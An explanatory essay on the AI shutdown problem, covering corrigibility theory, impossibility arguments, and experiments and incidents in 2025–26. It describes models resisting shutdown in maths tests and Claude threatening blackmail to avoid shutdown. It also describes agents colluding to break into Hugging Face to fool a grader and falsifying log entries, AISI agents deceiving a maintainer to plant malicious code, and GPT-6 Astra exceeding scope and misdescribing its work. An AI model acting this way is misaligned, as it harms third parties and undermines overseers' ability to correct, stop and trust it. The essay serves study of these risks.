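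Some robots should ignore their passengers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It should not give him an off switch, because the car has the information it needs to act correctly and he doesn't understand driving. But a very capable machine might treat an adult the same way. The more it learned about what she wanted, the further down the table it would move, and the more often she would have to be right for it to keep deferring to her. This is a milder form of premise 4 of the old argument, that people cannot tame a mind as strong as theirs.

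The robot might also find out what its owner wants without asking her. Suppose it could disable the switch and learn for certain from her letters whether she loves the tree. This would be worth 7, while waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time would be worth only 6. A robot that cared about her wishes would therefore disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their game, in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information.

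*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that the game assumes the robot is already trying to give people what they want, and nobody knows how to ensure that. If faulty training left the robot caring about tidy lawns instead, it would have no reason to spare the tree even after learning that its owner loved it.

### Paying a robot not to mind

People who build a machine may give it the wrong aims, so they need it to accept correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents normally have reasons to resist. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases their requirements as saying that the system should shut down when asked, leave people free to press the shutdown button, and not try to get the button pressed.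 Any new systems it builds should also be corrigible.

This is a much smaller task than writing down human values. Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, which gives the system as much reward for being shut down as it could have expected if nobody had pressed the shutdown button.

Suppose the coffee robot's designer gives it a reward of 0.9 whenever someone switches it off, equal to its chance of success if it stays on. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9. Disabling the switch is worth only 0.85, so the robot no longer has a reason to disable it.

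But it has no reason to look after the switch either. If it could raise its chance of success to 0.91 by repairing the coffee grinder with a piece of the switch's cable, it would cut the cable. It would also have no reason to tell its owner that the switch was broken, or that she had misunderstood what it was doing. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference article on the approach, lists conditions that a solution should meet, including wanting to preserve the switch and not wanting to prevent or cause a press. Compensation deals with preventing and causing a press much better than with preserving the switch.

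The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four researchers worked, announced the results in a blog post. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reports that no proposal met all the researchers' requirements and calls the problem "wide-open".

### Thornley's theorems and his way round them

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 whether the difficulty lay in particular designs or in something more general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out one of his results. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that:

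- the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C)
- they do not depend on which other options happen to be available
- it plans by working backwards from the end
- it cares only about what results, and not about whether anyone has tampered with the button.

Suppose the button has a 20% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 5% if the agent tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent values the future at 10 if nobody presses the button and at 6 if somebody does. The expected value is then 9.2 for leaving the button alone, 9.8 for trying to prevent a press and 6.4 for trying to cause one, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If the two values were swapped, trying to cause a press would have the highest expected value. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers one of these futures to the other will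 try to bring about the one it prefers.

The last assumption is the easiest to question. An honest butler does not open his employer's safe even when he wants what is inside, because he cares about what he does as well as what he ends up with. A designer could try to give a machine a similar aversion to tampering. She would then have to make the aversion strong enough for every task and define tampering broadly enough to include talking the owner out of pressing the button.

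Thornley proposed a different solution, in which the agent has no preference between being shut down earlier and later, but doesn't value the two equally either. Someone who values two £10 notes equally will take whichever comes with an extra penny. But someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn after the law firm offers another £100 a year. Decision theorists say that such a person has incomplete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences between shorter and longer runs would not give anything up to change when it shuts down. It would still prefer fetching two coffees to fetching one in the same length of time, so it could be useful.

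Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. They reduced an agent's reward each time it chose a run length it had chosen before. The agents learned to vary the length at random, while still collecting coins efficiently within each run. The experiment does not show that the pattern would hold for a language model with access to a company's computers, which is a very different setting from a grid world.

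An old objection to incomplete preferences is that they can leave an agent worse off. The undecided graduate might swap the law job with the extra £100 for the job in music, and then swap that for the law job without the £100. He can avoid this by remembering what he has turned down and refusing anything worse. A designer could give a machine the same rule, but it would be one more thing to get right in training.

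### Designs from 2024 to 2026

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. In its version of the off-switch game, a person sends the robot a shutdown instruction and information about which tasks she prefers. The robot's preferences about tasks and its preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

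With a non-Archimedean utility, some things matter so much that no amount of anything else can make up for them. This would fix LeCun's safeguard, whose penalty was too small once the task was valuable enough. If leaving the switch alone had absolute priority, the value of the task would make no difference. But if walking past the switch had a one-in-a-billion chance of damaging it, the robot might refuse to go to the kitchen at all. *Corrigibility Transformation* criticises an earlier proposal for a related fault, which is that it treats very small chances of carrying on after a shutdown command as if they were certainties.

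*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to change an existing goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. Roughly, the agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could block an update without penalty, and receives that amount even when it accepts the update. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the update. Unlike the off-switch game, this method does not require the original goal to be good.

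*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assigns separate scores to obeying the off switch and to other safety values, and ranks them all above the score for the task. The paper proves that if a system learns each score accurately enough and plans well enough, its chance of violating any of the requirements stays below a certain limit. But the accuracy is measured on average, so a system can meet that condition and still be badly wrong in an unusual situation, which is when someone is most likely to use the off switch.

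Another design, proposed in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), gives an agent the final goal of being shut down. Its owner withholds the shutdown button until it has done its work. If the agent escaped her control, it would press the button itself and stop. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. A robot butler might start breaking plates, for example. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not very serious. That is plausible when the owner can easily switch the robot off, since it loses nothing by asking her to, but less plausible when she has a strong reason to keep it running.

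### What developers ask their models to do

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their language models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its editions from late 2025, tells models not to preserve themselves, avoid shutdown or gather resources as ends in themselves. Anthropic's document for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or escape from them.

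Anthropic's reason for wanting oversight resembles the reasoning in the off-switch game. Training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. But Anthropic does not want the model's cooperation to depend on such doubts, so it asks Claude to accept oversight even when Claude is confident that it knows better. This covers the bottom row of the table, where a robot that is certain has no reason to defer.

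Letting a model object also reduces the conflict Wiener saw between intelligence and subservience. The model can use its judgement to criticise an order without stopping people from correcting the model. Similarly, a hospital pharmacist can refuse to fill a prescription without stopping the doctor from doing their job.

These documents describe what the companies want, but training may not produce it. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. In another method, an AI does much of the judging, using written principles. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* objects that such methods combine every norm into a single score, so nothing guarantees that a model will obey the off switch when that conflicts with finishing a task.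 The objection is right about guarantees, but only testing can show how often a well-trained model would get the conflict wrong.

### The claim that control is provably impossible

If mathematics ruled out control, better training would not help. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that mathematics rules out total containment. It uses Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which means telling correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If one could, somebody could write a program that obtained a prediction about itself and then did the opposite, like the device that always lights the lamp that was not predicted.

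The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues has four steps:

1. Suppose there were a perfect harm-checker, which could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new one that runs T in isolation and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since no program can do this for every T, a perfect harm-checker is impossible.

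They then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. It follows that no procedure could always stop such a machine when it was about to do harm and always let it act when it was not. They accept that approximate methods might make the error rate very small, but not zero.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using Rice's theorem. This 1953 result extends the halting problem to every question about what a program computes, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The paper also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that, in any consistent formal system rich enough to reason about such an AI, some true statements about the AI's safety would have no proof.

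Part of Yampolskiy's broader case is a paradox about an AI that follows orders literally and is told "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so in his view it is out of control either way. But the paradox shows only that some orders make no sense. A sergeant who shouts "Disobey!" at a recruit has not lost control of him, because he can still order the recruit to sit down.

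He also cites results from other fields, such as a theorem by Conant and Ashby that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. He infers that people could not control a superintelligence because they could not model it in full. This doesn't follow, because a regulator needs a model only of what it is trying to regulate. A driver can keep to the speed limit without knowing how the engine works. People might still know too little about a superintelligence to direct it, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

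His point about copying is stronger. Even if a company proved that its AI was safe, someone could copy the program, remove whatever made it safe, and spread the altered version, which the proof would not cover.

### Programs built to be checked

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers need to check only the program they are going to run, not every possible program. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people have still proved particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

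The toy cart on its 1,000 numbered squares followed a rule that sometimes tripled its number, and its maker could not easily tell where it would go. Suppose she changes the rule so that the cart always moves to the square with half its number, rounded down. Each move at least halves the number, so the cart can never leave the track and gets home from any square in at most nine moves. She can be sure of this without testing any starting square, because she chose a rule that was easy to reason about.

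Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that programs do what their specifications require, work in much the same way. They have verified train scheduling software and an operating system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose applying the approach to AI. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that designers can start from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned and combine them into endlessly many systems with the same guarantee. The proposal would also require every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

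Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that verification works only for restricted programs, and that a machine that helped with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER answers that a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs, because real problems are not arbitrary. This answer is weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run new programs, many of which do not yet exist when someone checks the agent.

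Even so, the proof rules out only a perfect controller, one that blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one. A more cautious controller could block whatever it could not show to be safe, though it would also block many harmless programs. A time limit helps too, since an operator who stops every program after ten minutes does not need to know whether it would have stopped by itself.

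Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes the use of Rice's theorem. He finds that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether a machine has a given trait, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral. Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, but whether a machine hurts anyone also depends on its surroundings, because the same program might move a toy arm or a crane.

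### Networks that nobody wrote

None of these replies gives developers a way to verify the systems they have. The maker of the cart could prove that it would come home because she had picked a simple rule for that purpose. A large language model's rule consists of billions of weights that training adjusted, and nobody chose them to be easy to reason about.

The main difficulty in proving that a language model is harmless is stating exactly what to prove. Mathematicians can state exactly what it means for a cart to stay on its track, but nobody has an exact definition of harm that covers medical advice, computer code and jokes. Fox counts this among the obstacles to any proof, since people would have to state their wishes precisely enough for a machine. The halting problem is a lesser obstacle, because a typical language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word, so its developers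 know that each step will finish.

Researchers can prove some narrow facts about small networks, for example that slightly brightening a particular photograph will not change how the network labels it. Proving that a model will never resist shutdown is much harder, because the proof would have to cover every conversation the model might have and every tool it might use. Even a vocabulary of only 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ different messages that are ten words or fragments long.

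Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of adding it to a finished model. That would give people better grounds for confidence than a published list of the developers' hopes. But developers would have to give up their current way of making language models, which is to train a very large network and then find out what it does.

Developers who cannot check a network can still build parts around it that they can check. A small program that cuts the power at six o'clock, or refuses every payment above £100, is simple enough to verify line by line. It limits what the network can do without anyone having to know the network's goals. But the proof covers only that program. If the network can persuade an employee to make the payment instead, the money will be lost even though the program worked correctly.

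## What have AI systems done when told to stop or to stay within limits?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will always accept shutdown, so researchers have to test whether one does. They give a model a task, order it to stop before it has finished, and record what it does. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported the best-known of these experiments in 2025 and later extended them.

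### Maths problems with a shutdown in the middle

In Palisade's experiments, a model solved a series of maths problems and had to request each new one. Partway through, a message warned it that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Allowing the shutdown meant leaving the task unfinished. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the most comprehensive version, which tested thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

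How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. When Palisade told them to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%. These models had the same kind of reason to avoid shutdown as the coffee robot. A strong enough instruction outweighed that reason, much as a large enough penalty makes the robot leave its switch alone.

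Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a similar test with a robot dog. A language model used the dog's camera to steer it on patrol round a room with a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the camera showed someone pressing the button, the model sometimes interfered with the shutdown, in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials. With only ten real trials, the true rate for the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the real and simulated rates may not differ. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made interference rarer in the simulation but did not end it.

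### Was the order to stop unclear?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models had simply received two conflicting orders and could not tell which took priority. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports their own version of the maths test, mainly with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each variant 1,000 times and counted the model as obeying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down.

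| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| Only the task, then the shutdown notice | 7% |
| Also, in advance, to comply with any shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The first figure looks worse than it is, because the strict count classes a model as disobedient if it tried to save its work or hand in its answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also obeyed every time in the last three variants, over about 500 runs each.

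The last two rows are good evidence against a wish to survive. A model that wanted to stay on for its own sake would have as much reason to avoid shutdown after the task as during it, and even more if a newer model was about to replace it. The evidence would be stronger if the model had clearly believed the threat. In a third of the disobedient runs without advance instructions, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. With advance instructions, disobedience was much rarer, but this possibility came up in 89% of the disobedient runs.

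A model that obeyed in all 1,000 test runs could still disobey sometimes. If it disobeyed in 0.3% of cases, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that failure rate, a service that interrupted its models a million times a day would see 3,000 failures a day. Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their own test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the DeepMind wording.

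The researchers see the danger as accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. A reader objected in the comments that the model might still have worked out that shutdown would obstruct its goal, and merely given its instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that this reasoning could be limited to one task and one obstacle, and need not reflect a general tendency to stay on. The results fit this narrower explanation well. But even such limited reasoning is a problem for control, because someone who sees a machine doing harm needs the command "stop" to work even if they haven't already explained which instructions take priority.

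Thorstad adds that the maths test was a single task involving no significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. His last point applies only to the runs in which models were instructed to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all usually resisted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a software weakness to obtain a hidden code. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked them to attack any outside company.

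*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

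The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. Each agent was told to obtain its code through one particular weakness, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that this was impossible in 30 to 40% of the tasks. The agents soon worked out the codes another way. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's grader did not check the method, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

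Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. The grader was the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30, but the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

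OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also points to impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also blames its training, which had rewarded some earlier cheating, and the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." and carried on. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts still fit Carreira's remark, since the agents were after information, but they don't fit the suggestion that the agents did not see their work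 as cheating.

A few agents refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a real person for data, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected. One hesitated over running unauthorised code until another agent wrote "GO". Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Some agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to crash their own runs or make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. This is hard to reconcile with a will to survive. But the agents did have a will of their own in the sense that their goals differed from their owner's. OpenAI had given each agent a separate task, and within days hundreds were working on a shared project that no person had assigned.

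The investigators had six days at OpenAI and too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They caught it making mistakes, and because the same model had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also redact their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries they found were small tests of ways to fool the grader, and agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

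### A working switch that nobody used

OpenAI could have stopped these agents at any time but did not know it needed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and testing resumed two days later.

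Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Wiener's comparison with ataxia fits this case closely because the switch worked, but nobody had the information needed to use it.

OpenAI says it could have had that information. The company has monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the model was over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both figures come from tests the company ran afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

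### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later that month, some agents targeted real people during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted challenges on simulated computer networks. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see what the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

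| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs. That figure overstates how often it would do so independently, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

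In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended narrowly on human vigilance.

The agents did not break out of the institute's isolated test environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes. No one had told them not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. A locksmith testing a bank's vault knows without being told that he must not trick the neighbours into helping him. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed. AISI is not sure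 when the agents understood that their actions were real.

In later tests, an AI system sometimes broke limits even when they were stated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* summarises AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which all the people and targets were simulated. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. It sometimes continued even after the instructions said that anything not listed was out of bounds. In its reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged this limit, then argued that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

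OpenAI's usual safeguards were off in these tests, and the model may have realised that the targets were not real and nobody would get hurt. It still failed to follow an instruction much clearer than the first one in the maths tests.

### A more persistent model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it inaccurately described what it had done.

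Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

This is some evidence that training a system to overcome obstacles may also teach it to treat limits as obstacles. Evidence from one model is not enough to establish the link, and OpenAI was still investigating why the new version was worse at staying in scope.

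### Warning shots and plot extenders

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and said its models were now capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. On this reading, the agents' behaviour is an early form of a problem that is still manageable but will become harder to stop.

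Other writers think this misdescribes the machines. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a Noema essay written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) calls the idea of rogue AI a contradiction. Such a machine would have general intelligence yet follow an order literally to the point of ruin, but Archer thinks general intelligence includes the ability to step back when a plan turns out to make no sense. He says language models lack this ability. He calls them "plot extenders" because they continue a story from the words they already have and cannot question the story itself. He therefore attributes what looks like rebellion to the limits of their intelligence.

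Amanda Gefter's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) argues that stories about an AI's will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. She begins with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a visual puzzle and lied to him about being a robot. Gefter calls this "wildly misleading" and points to the transcripts of the test. Her advice to check the records is sound, but the records don't always support her view. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack made the agents look more aware of what they were doing than the early press reports had.

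The critics have a strong case about survival. If models had a strong drive to stay on, they should resist shutdown after finishing a task as well as before, and they should not give up their own runs to help others. The evidence contradicts both predictions. The best-known apparent exception is a 2025 experiment, described by Thorstad, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Archer can reply that a secret and a deadline almost dictate what happens next, as in the plot of a thriller.

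His view also predicts that failures will be more common when the task makes no sense and when the surrounding text encourages them. Both patterns appeared in July. Most of the tasks the agents discussed were ones no model had ever solved, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack joined in, usually soon after reading the board.

The agents that refused are harder for Archer to explain. One read the others' messages, called what they were doing "clearly unethical" and declined to help, which looks like stepping back from a plot. Archer could say that refusing is another familiar plot, but then it is hard to see what a language model could do that would count against his theory. His contradiction also depends on a demanding definition of general intelligence, and a machine that doesn't meet it can still hack into a company. The essay's subtitle acknowledges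 that these systems pose risks. The National's editorial denied that AI has free will, but that does not remove the danger either.

On the warning-shot reading, violations should become more frequent or more serious as models grow more capable and persistent, unless developers intervene. AISI's figures for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fit this, as does the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the figures cover only three models from one company, and capability is not the only influence. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both usually resisted until they were told to comply. GPT-5 then always obeyed, while Grok 4 mostly did not. The difference probably comes from how their makers trained them.

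Capability seems to affect mainly how much damage an agent can do when it goes wrong, while training and instructions affect how often that happens. The two readings lead to the most different predictions when a very capable model is clearly told to stop partway through a long task. If Archer is right, a clear enough order should make the model stop as reliably as Gemini did in the maths test. If July was a warning, clear orders should fail more often as tasks become longer and models more persistent.

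### What the pauses show

In 2026, developers could still stop their systems when they decided to. After the break-in, OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs and locked away the weights of the research model responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert, although the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

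Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, reached a public chatbot even though OpenAI had meant to keep it offline. A monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

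This was much faster than in July, when the alarm came after the attack was over, but still slow, given how much a machine can do in two hours. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity was false. Either this alert was ranked lower, staff first took it for a false alarm, or they did not follow the rule.

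For several days in July, OpenAI failed to direct its agents, but it could still stop them. Its account describes no agent that prevented the company from ending a run. This is evidence against the claim that control is already lost, and better evidence than a laboratory test, because the systems were real and the company had a commercial interest in continuing.

However, the agents were trying to pass a test and had little reason to resist a shutdown, so the pauses were a weak test of whether the switch would work on agents that did resist. The agents that gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster had the kind of access that a machine might use to interfere with a shutdown if it had a reason to stay on. The switch also worked partly because the models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. It would not stop copies running elsewhere, whether a machine had made them or the company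 had published the weights.

OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra at the easiest possible moment, before any customers had come to depend on it.
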